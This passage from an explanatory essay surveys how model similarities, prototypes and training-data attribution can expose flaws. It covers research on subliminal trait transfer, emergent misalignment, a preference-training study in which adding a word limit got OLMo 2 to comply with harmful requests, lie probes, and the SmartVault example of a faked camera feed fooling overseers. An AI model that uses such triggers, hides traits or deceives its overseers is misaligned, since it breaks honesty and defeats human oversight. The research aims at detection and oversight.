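Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate, and they do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, still lists shortcuts as a critical challenge and warns that even visually clear prototypes can depend on text markers in X-rays or coloured marks on skin. It describes one remedy, which is to take prototypes only from the relevant anatomy, for example by masking everything outside a tumour.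 That would exclude a tag in the corner, but not compression, which affects the tumour too.

### Do the matches look alike to people?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked crowd workers to judge ProtoPNet, five of its successors and one method that extracts concepts without classifying. In one experiment, workers saw two matches at a time, each made up of a prototype and the patch the model had matched with it, and chose the match in which the prototype and patch looked more alike. Over 1,156 such pairs of matches, a method called TesNet won 71.9% of its comparisons, the highest rate, followed by ProtoPNet with 64.5%.

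A method can win such a comparison even if none of its matches look good. Davoodi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 1,984 new pairs, in which workers could also answer "both" or "none". The workers accepted only 43.0% of TesNet's matches and a smaller share of every other method's.

The workers also judged whether each prototype made sense on its own, and tried to guess a model's output from its ten best-matching prototypes:

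| Method | Prototype makes sense on its own | Prototype and patch look alike | Workers guessed the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People could usually predict what ProtoPNet would answer, although they saw no resemblance in most of its matches. They saw a class number and a relative score beside each prototype, so they could add up the scores for each class without understanding why any patch matched. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's output. Predicting a model's answers from its examples is therefore weak evidence of understanding its notion of similarity.

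The low resemblance is a failure for a method meant to give readable explanations, but it could help an overseer, because a match that looks wrong is a reason to investigate.

### Prototypes in language models

Some language models also use prototypes and show the user a training text for each one. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found two ways these explanations can misdescribe the model.

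The first concerns which prototype the user sees. To score a class, the model multiplies each prototype's similarity by its weight and adds the results, but two leading designs pick the "most influential" prototype by similarity alone. A prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 would add 0.18 to the score, while one with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 2 would add 1.0. The user would see the first prototype, although the second added more to the score.

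The text shown to the user is also a problem, because the model doesn't use it in its computation. The model computes with the prototype, and the user reads the training text whose representation is closest to that prototype. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between prototype and text in two designs and found a gap for every prototype.

Koulogeorge and colleagues' remedy ranks prototypes by similarity times weight, allows only positive weights, and moves each prototype onto the representation of its text. Average accuracy rose slightly for two designs and fell by 2.9 percentage points for a third. The displayed text now takes part in the computation, but, as they acknowledge, the explanation is still only as interpretable as the language model that produces the representations. The remedy would not reveal a JPEG-like flaw, since ProtoPNet already places its prototypes on training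 patches.

Work from 2026 mostly tries to make prototypes more varied or more relevant. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that several prototypes often end up on the same part of the image, and Lin (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, forces each one to specialise in a different feature. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, used automatic measures to test prototypes. They trained networks on broad classes and checked whether the prototypes matched the input's narrower class, which the networks had never seen. On average, their design did about twice as well as an earlier one. They also scored how closely prototypes resemble the input, but that score would not have caught the JPEG flaw, because those patches did resemble each other.

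### When neighbours helped

Several studies have found that nearest neighbours help people judge a model. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to decide whether an image network's label was right. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

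On ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, people shown neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people shown no explanation. People shown neighbours also did better than people shown any of the heatmaps. But on dog breeds, neighbours reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

The neighbours always came from the predicted class, so they matched the label whether it was right or wrong. This did little harm when people knew the classes, because anyone can tell a photograph of one familiar object from three photographs of another. Few people can do this for 120 dog breeds, and a misclassified dog tends to look very much like its neighbours. An overseer who relies on a model because they lack the expertise to do the task has the same difficulty spotting errors.

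In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this by showing people the alternatives. They recruited 60 people to check a bird-identification network's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw five training images of the predicted species, while the other saw one image from each of the network's five most probable species.

| | Five images of the predicted species | One image of each of five species |
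|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right answers that people accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw only the predicted species missed more than three-quarters of the errors. Showing the alternatives more than doubled the share they caught, but it also made people doubt more of the right answers.

The network is normally right 88.6% of the time, rather than half the time as in the experiment, so 114 of 1,000 ordinary answers would be wrong. If people rejected answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw one species would reject 25 wrong answers and 80 right ones, and those who saw five would reject 56 wrong answers and 179 right ones. About 24% of the rejected answers would be wrong in both groups. Showing five species would help people find about twice as many errors, but it would also produce about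 twice as many false alarms and lower their overall accuracy. That could still be a good trade for an overseer if a false alarm only means taking a second look.

Nguyen and colleagues also used neighbours to correct the network automatically. They trained a separate comparator to decide whether two images show the same species, and used it to compare the input with the nearest image from each of the ten most probable species. Accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.6% when they multiplied the network's scores by the comparator's, and was 87.7% with the comparator's scores alone. When they replaced the comparator with cosine similarity in the network's own representation, accuracy was only 60.2%, so the neighbours helped to correct the network only after further training had changed how they were compared.

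### When neighbours change what people see

An overseer normally checks a model against their own judgement of the image, but seeing the neighbours can affect that judgement too. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 people photographs and asked whether each was about baseball and whether a classifier would label it as baseball. After a first round of 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, based on features from the classifier's network.

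The neighbours helped people predict the classifier. In the last round, people who saw them predicted 14.3 of its 20 labels correctly, and the others predicted 12.8. This is a modest success, because the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every round, so anyone who always predicted the true label would have scored 14.

At the same time, people became worse at recognising baseball. Those who saw neighbours classified 98.9% of the photographs correctly in the first round, before the neighbours appeared, but only 92.4% and 93.4% afterwards. The other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the photographs as the machine did. The researchers deliberately chose many photographs with neighbours from the wrong class, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. An overseer could guard against it by writing down their own answer before looking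 at the neighbours.

Neighbours can also make an error seem more forgivable. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. People who saw the nearest neighbours rated the network's mistakes as "less incorrect" than people who did not, but the two groups rated correct readings the same. In a sense the more lenient group was right, since misreading a 6 that looks like a 0 is understandable, but neighbours that help an overseer understand an error may also make it seem less serious.

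### Influential examples that nobody can read

In most of these studies, a careful person could have found the flaw in the examples. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the examples strongly affect a model but contain no flaw that a person could find.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they take a second copy of the original model, the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists without ever showing it the instruction. In some cases, the student then names cats much more often than before when they ask for its favourite animal.

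*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues could not identify a model's trait from the numbers it wrote by any method they tried, including asking other language models to judge the data. A careful reader might be able to work out the trait if, for example, a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives.

Hadley and Gultepe then tested whether the link depends on what the model has learned about cats. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the link depended on that learning, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that the trait passes from teacher to student largely through accidental connections that they share. If so, the numbers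 carry information about cats only for a model with the same accidental connections.

The effect is fragile, at least in the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set. It also usually faded when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. With the same prompt, one student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but with an empty prompt it reached only 12.9%. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public.

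Training data attribution should suit this problem, because it scores examples by their effect without requiring anyone to interpret them. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried it on three language models with three animals each in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They ranked the number lists by estimated influence on the model's choice of animal, then retrained on different parts of the ranking.

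An influence function worked very well for one model's preference for dogs. The 30% of lists it picked out were enough to produce the full effect. When it ranked individual tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), the top 10% were enough. The ranking was much less useful for the same model's preference for elephants, and in another model, ranking whole lists made almost no difference except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent reason for this. Gradient cosine, which Hanawa and colleagues had recommended, had no significant effect in more than a third of the tests.

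Even when the ranking is right, an overseer who reads the top lists sees only numbers and cannot judge whether the explanation is plausible. To find out whether it is correct, they have to retrain the model, as Weckbecker and colleagues did. They also have to know the trait in advance, because the influence scores start from questions that the model answered with the animal in question. Inoculation prompting, a preventive method described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), also requires knowing the trait, because it adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples.

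## When have a model's own similarities exposed a flaw?

People have used the items that a model treats as similar to find wrong labels, shortcuts, and training data that weakened a safeguard. In the best of these cases, researchers retrained the model to check that they had found the cause. But the same methods have failed on behaviours that looked easier to trace.

### Wrong labels and shortcut words

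One early use was finding mislabeled training examples. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), calculated each example's influence on its own loss, which is now called self-influence. They tested this on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first corrected the labels with fewer checks than starting with the highest losses or choosing at random.

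The softmax formula helps explain why this works. With the plain gradient dot product, an example's self-influence at the output layer is ‖p − y‖² × ‖h‖², the squared length of its error times the squared length of its representation. Suppose the filter gives an email a 0.9 probability of being spam. If the label is "spam", the error is (−0.1, 0.1), with squared length 0.02. If the label is "not spam", the error is (0.9, −0.9), with squared length 1.62, which is 81 times as large. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) adds that clean examples usually score low because other data support them. Pruthi and colleagues used TracIn for the same purpose in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that TracIn finds mislabelled examples much better than influence functions do.

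A high score shows only that the label conflicts with the model's prediction, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the arthritis network's training set had also included an untagged patient with arthritis, at (0, 0.9). That patient would be correctly labeled but have a self-influence of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for the tagged arthritic patient. A radiologist who checked the X-ray would find a diseased joint and might doubt the network instead of the label.

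Neighbours have revealed shortcuts too. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, trained BERT on 1,666 pairs of sentences to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and his feet are not touching the ground. BERT wrongly classified this as a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs all mentioned purple clothes and had the label "contradiction", but none involved jumping. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT associated colours with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which estimates each word's influence on a prediction by changing the input, and found that the colour words had a large influence.

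They then trained BERT on a larger set that included pairs that crowd workers had edited to change the correct answer. BERT now classified the jumping man example correctly, but the neighbours of another misclassified pair suggested a new shortcut, predicting "contradiction" for pairs containing "not". "Not" appeared in about 60% of the new training set and 37% of the original. Accuracy fell by 10% on pairs that contain a negation but whose second sentence follows from the first.

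Rajani and colleagues also retrained BERT without the 10% of training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing a random 10%. The neighbours therefore mattered for the model's performance, but the evidence about colours came from LIME and from people who read the sentences.

### A safeguard that preference training weakened

The clearest recent case concerns OLMo 2, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Its developers used preference training, in which a model sees pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to make the accepted response more likely than the rejected one. They published the 378,000 pairs and the versions of the model from before and after this stage.

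Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that preference training had made a model comply with some harmful requests. For example, before the training, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, even when the request ended with "no more than 50 words". After the training, it still refused the original request but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the word limit was added.

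To trace this behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri turned both the change in the model and each training pair into a list of numbers:

1. Take a prompt that the two versions answer differently. Run both answers through the earlier version, average the activations over each answer, and subtract the earlier version's average from the later version's. This gives the behaviour difference vector.
2. Take a training pair and run both responses through the earlier version in the same way. Subtract the rejected response's average from the accepted one's. This gives the data-point difference vector.
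3. Rank the training pairs by the cosine between the two vectors.

A pair scores highly if the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new behaviour differs from the old.

The subtraction matters because a strongly represented topic can otherwise dominate the comparison. Suppose the model represents a response with two numbers, one for its topic and one for whether it complies. A false rumour about a competitor is at (5, 1), and a refusal to write one is at (5, 0), so the behaviour difference vector is (0, 1). The training data contain two pairs:

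| Training pair | Accepted response | Rejected response | Cosine between differences | Cosine between the rumour and the accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude story; the accepted response complies | (−5, 1) | (−5, 0) | 1 | −0.92 |
| False rumour; the accepted response refuses | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | −1 | 0.98 |

An ordinary search for similar responses would identify the pair about false rumours as the cause, but that pair trains the model to refuse. Subtracting removes the effect of the topic and instead identifies the crude story, which trains the model to comply.

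Xiao and Aranguri built their actual vector from 150 prompts, selected from 8,000 written by another language model. They kept prompts that drew a harmful answer only from the later version and only with a formatting instruction. Adding the averaged vector to the earlier version's activations made it comply with harmful requests too, but only with a formatting instruction. In the five highest-scoring training pairs, the request was crude or explicit, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied.

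They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training. On 120 prompts from real users, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63%. Removing pairs ranked by a language model that scored toxicity, or by a gradient method, reduced the rate less, although both methods did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed the smallest number of pairs. Once they had the vector, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. The retrained model was about as good at mathematics and following instructions as before, but it refused harmless requests slightly more often.

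When they swapped the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs instead, harmful responses fell by 78% and performance in mathematics dropped a little. Unlike removing the pairs, swapping their labels gives the model thousands of new examples of refusing, which could reduce harmful responses whatever had caused them. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the pairs caused the behaviour.

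They obtained the largest reduction, 84%, by removing every pair that contained a response from any of four language models, out of the twenty that had written the data. But each ranking method pointed to a different set of four, so this result is weaker evidence about which models were responsible.

### Searching without a query

Xiao and Aranguri built the vector for a behaviour they had already noticed in a public collection of conversations, where many prompts had the same unusual format. Because this approach requires knowing what to look for, they also tried a method that needs no query. They computed a difference vector for each of a random set of user prompts and training pairs, measured the cosine between every prompt and every pair, and grouped those with similar patterns.

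One group contained changes in formatting, and another contained longer greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. The accepted training responses complied with the requests in one of these groups but refused them in the other, so the pairs in that second group should have taught the model to refuse, yet it learned to answer.

Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that this method alone would have rediscovered the original behaviour. The groups mixed harmful requests with and without a formatting instruction. An overseer could have learned that the model had become more compliant, but would have had to work out what triggered the change. They would also have had to read the groups and recognise that harmful answers were a problem and longer greetings were not.

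### Predicting what preference training will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, search for such changes before preference training begins. In theory, the best possible outcome of this training gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward, and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, each contribution multiplies the probability by its own factor. With β = 1, for example, a contribution of 0.7 from an answer's length roughly doubles a long answer's probability relative to that of an otherwise identical short one. This happens whether or not the developers wanted long answers.

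To find the concepts that a dataset rewards, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many narrow features, only a few of them active at a time. They clustered features that tend to appear together, and separately clustered the training pairs by what both responses were about. For each combination of feature cluster and pair cluster, they measured how much more often the features appeared in accepted responses than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the data. They applied this method to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Ai2's OLMo 3, using activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

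The predictions closely matched the changes in the trained model's responses, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.9. For particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. But Bhalla and colleagues used the same features to make the predictions and to measure the outcomes, so a high R² cannot show that people have understood what the features mean. Other tests support some of the interpretations. Judging by the features, the data would teach the model to answer unsafe requests, and after training it did refuse fewer of them on standard safety benchmarks.

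The method also found behaviours that nobody had thought to test. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the work as part of a commercial product, describes three. The trained model praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although it had not become more flattering overall. It invented links when people asked for resources on sensitive topics. It readily wrote stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) contrasts these stories with the harmful answers, which researchers already knew to look for.

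Bhalla and colleagues could not always remove the behaviours they found. For harmful requests, the most reliable remedy was reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score from the reward during training. It worked fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tried to remove four rarer behaviours. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. When they removed questionable fan fiction from the preference data, training still made the model more willing to write it. They found many more such stories in data from an earlier stage of OLMo's training, and suggest that preference training had amplified something the model had already learned.

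### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

Influence functions usually start from a single test answer, which can favour training examples that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a concept instead. Let v be a direction in the model's activations that stands for a concept such as "evil", and let a(x) be the activations for a text x. The dot product f(x) = v·a(x) then measures how strongly the model represents the concept when it processes x. Ignoring the sign, the score of a training example z is

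∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of f(x) with respect to the parameters. An ordinary influence function has the gradient of the test answer's loss in its place. The new score estimates how training on z changes the strength of the concept, not the probability of particular words.

Kowal and colleagues show that two faster scores approximate Concept Influence. Projection Difference subtracts the activations for the model's current answer from those for the training answer, then takes the dot product with v. Vector Filter takes the dot product of v with the training answer's activations alone. If the training answer and the model's current answer both score 5 for evil, Projection Difference is 0, because training on the example would change little, while Vector Filter is 5. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with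 Concept Influence.

They tested these scores on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. When developers fine-tune a model on flawed data from one narrow area, such as code with security holes, the model can start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The wider harm mostly disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as teaching material, so flawed content alone does not explain it.

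Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. This substantially reduced the rating on all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked best on each. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the evil rating was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

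The scores that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. On a real dataset of human-written conversations, however, Vector Filter did best. Training on all the conversations raised a benchmark score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil rating of 0.8.

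Concept Influence's rankings were also easier to interpret. For a harmful answer about revenge that mentioned privacy and identity checks, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Concept Influence used the model's own representation of evil, but people chose evil as the concept to trace.

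### Which bad advice does the damage?

In the four datasets, the researchers knew which half was flawed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested whether some flawed examples do more damage than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to 44 varied questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each test, so the differences are unlikely to come from a single unusual run.

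WildGuard, a separate model that detects harmful text, was less useful for choosing which examples to remove. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. How harmful an example looks is therefore a poor guide to how much general harm a model learns from it.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. For bad advice about cars, most correlations between different models were only 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice some were negative. OLMo's own scores worked best for choosing which examples to remove from its training data. This is one of the strongest arguments for using a model's own measure of similarity, because another model's scores may identify bad advice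 accurately without predicting what this model will learn from it.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made the influential examples so harmful. These examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by wrongness, confidence and three other properties changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence. An overseer could use the influence ranking to reduce the harm without learning what was wrong with the advice.

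In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the cause in individual tokens. They compared a Llama model before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and scored each token in the training answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. For a small update, this increase is the dot product of the token's gradient with the total parameter change, so the score measures gradient similarity between one token and the fine-tuning as a whole.

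The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total score. Medical terms were rare among them, and words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were common. Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned smaller models on the same text but ignored the loss on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens:

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Ignoring a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
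| Ignoring the top 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Each of these results comes from a single training run. The highest-scoring tokens also tend to be harder to predict, so ignoring them removes more of the training signal than ignoring the same number of random tokens. Masud and Parvez suggest that unwarranted certainty causes much of the harm. After they adjusted for how predictable each token was, confident words remained common among the top tokens in Llama but mostly did not in Qwen.

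### When removing the blamed documents changes nothing

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected that an overseer could trace almost any unwanted behaviour in OLMo 3 to its training data, but they found that removing the documents blamed for a behaviour usually had no more effect than removing random ones.

They fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on 25,000 documents and picked seven behaviours that appeared after fine-tuning. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents using a language-model judge, a probe, similarity of activations, and EK-FAC, a version of the K-FAC influence estimate. They then retrained the model without the top 10% or 25% of documents and compared it with a model retrained without the same number of random documents.

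Refusal was the only behavior that clearly depended on the documents that the methods identified as responsible. Removing the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest for validating feelings did not reduce how often the model said "your feelings are valid", even though fewer than 0.2% of all the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also deleted every marker for bold text from the training data, and the model used bold in just as many answers as before.

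A flaw in the methods could have explained these failures, so the researchers tested the methods on data where they knew which documents were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 documents. This was half of the data, so random removal caught about half of the bad documents.

| Method | Bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
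|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Similarity of activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe worked well here, so Rosser and Lee could not simply blame the methods for the failures on ordinary behaviours. Filtering by influence removed more bad documents than filtering by activation similarity but reduced misalignment much less. Counting the bad documents a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining. The judge did best, even though it did not use the model's activations or gradients, whereas in the OLMo 2 study the difference vectors had beaten a judge.

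Tests with planted data can also be too easy. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that combines representations with their gradients, using it to search for harmful examples hidden in ordinary instructions. Across three models, 98.4% to 100% of the method's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% to 55.6% for the best gradient method. But Li and colleagues had planted a small set of examples to produce one particular behaviour, and a habit such as presenting both sides of an issue may not come from such a set.

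Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning did not teach the model most of the seven behaviours. Its earlier training had included many conversations with assistants, and fine-tuning may have made it act like an assistant more consistently, which brought out the other behaviours. They tested this by fine-tuning only on coding problems. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, although some were weaker. When they also fine-tuned on the documents to which their methods had attributed refusal, the model began to refuse harmful requests too.

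The researchers used a small, low-compute version of fine-tuning, which produced a much less reliable assistant than the published OLMo 3. When they started from a version of OLMo that had seen fewer assistant conversations, removing the documents identified by the attribution method worked somewhat better, especially for the behaviour of validating feelings. A full-scale run might give different results, but the failures are still a serious warning. An attribution method can always return the highest-scoring documents, even if no small group caused the behaviour.

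### What people had to supply

In each case, researchers needed more than the model's similarities to identify a flaw. Koh and Liang had labels to compare with the filter's predictions, and Rajani and colleagues started from answers they knew were wrong. Xiao and Aranguri compared two versions of a model, while Kowal and colleagues chose the concept of evil. The similarities then helped them find the responsible examples among thousands of others, which is much easier than deciding whether the model is wrong.

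Comparing versions can also miss flaws that both versions share. If both answer a prompt in the same harmful way, the behaviour difference vector is close to zero and there is nothing to trace. For example, if a hospital retrained the arthritis network on new X-rays and it relied on the tag both before and after, comparing the two versions would not reveal that reliance. The comparison shows only what a stage of training changed, so an overseer also needs some reason to trust the earlier version.

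Retraining adds evidence that the model's similarities cannot provide. A retraining test can count against an explanation, as it usually did in Rosser and Lee's study, whereas Roxanne's readings of her gas gauge could never have counted against the gauge. The test needs a comparison with removing documents at random, because losing any training data can weaken a behaviour. It also has to measure the behaviour separately from the ranking. Xiao and Aranguri did this by building their vector from one set of prompts and counting harmful answers on another.

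If removing the examples changes the behaviour, they contributed to it, but the test doesn't show which of their features mattered. If the behaviour persists, the examples may still have contributed, because the remaining documents may be enough to produce it. Leave-one-out scores miss the same joint effect on a smaller scale. If 40% of a dataset encourages a habit, removing the worst quarter of the documents still leaves many others that encourage it.

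Many of the successes on ordinary training data involve refusing harmful requests. OLMo 2 lost some of its refusals, Bhalla and colleagues had their most consistent success in restoring them, and refusal was Rosser and Lee's one clear exception. Refusal may be unusually easy to trace because training on unrelated material, such as code, does not produce it. The same methods may not work as well for flattery or political bias.

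Few overseers could run these tests on a commercial model. Ai2 points out that Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, the model versions saved between training stages and the training recipes, all of which were public for OLMo. Even with that access, retraining was the slowest and most expensive part of Rosser and Lee's small study.

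## Could they expose a model that deceives?

In most of the cases so far, a model's output matched its activations. The arthritis network, for example, predicted arthritis because its representation of the patient was similar to its representations of arthritic patients. But a model can also represent one thing and output another, and an overseer might then use the model's activations as evidence against its output.

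### Being wrong and lying

The arthritis network misclassifies the tagged healthy patient by mistake rather than through deception. Its second number, d = 0.1, indicates few signs of disease, but the tag has so much weight that d barely affects the output. No part of the network's computation represents the patient as healthy, so its activations cannot reveal a correct judgment that its output contradicts.

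Suppose a clinic earns money from every diagnosis. Its system reports arthritis for all tagged patients but books operations only for those with diseased joints. When it reports arthritis for the healthy patient, it contradicts a distinction that it acts on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give somebody a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Many experiments instead study lying, where a model asserts something it believes to be false. On Smith and colleagues' practical view of belief, a model believes something to the extent that assuming so helps us predict its behaviour, so the clinic's bookings are evidence of what its system believes.

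The circularity matters less for deception than for sincere errors because, as with the hospital tag, a difference between patients can affect what the system does only by changing its activations. If the bookings differ, the activations must differ too. There was no such guarantee for the network that ignored bone tumours. The overseer also doesn't have to accept the system's concept of disease, because a conflict between the bookings and the reports is a reason for distrust even if that concept is poor.

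But this shows only that the difference exists somewhere in the model. It may be too faint to affect which examples count as neighbours, like the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, or it may be in a layer that nobody checked. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the language model Llama 3.3 denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that it knows them. A probe for lies at layer 20 had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked them accurately.

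The difference may also appear only on inputs that nobody tested. If the clinic's system lied only about patients with one insurer, its activations for everyone else could look like those of an honest system.

Even a difference that explains one lie may not help an overseer recognise the next. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that looks up every response in an enormous table. Some responses could be lies, but those lies would have no common internal pattern. Language models do not work like this, but it is an open question whether their lies share such a pattern. Similarly, interrogators can sometimes catch liars because people tend to be stressed when they lie, but a person can lie without stress.

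### What is true and what a person would believe

Even if the relevant difference is present and easy to find, an overseer still needs to translate it into an answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is named after this problem and explains it with the SmartVault, an automated building that protects a diamond.

The SmartVault's predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted videos and approve the plans that look good. But some plans would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts the faked picture, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering.

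*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then considers adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could answer every training question correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

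| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber openly takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last case, for which people cannot supply reliable labels. Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and a faked picture fools them in 10. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator. An overseer who relied on it would mistake their own beliefs for the model's knowledge.

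Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more as a possible remedy, because the direct translator gives different answers in two situations that look the same on camera. But a reporter could also get this reward by randomising its answers.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, perhaps a method could find the truth without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

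1. Answer each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for each version.
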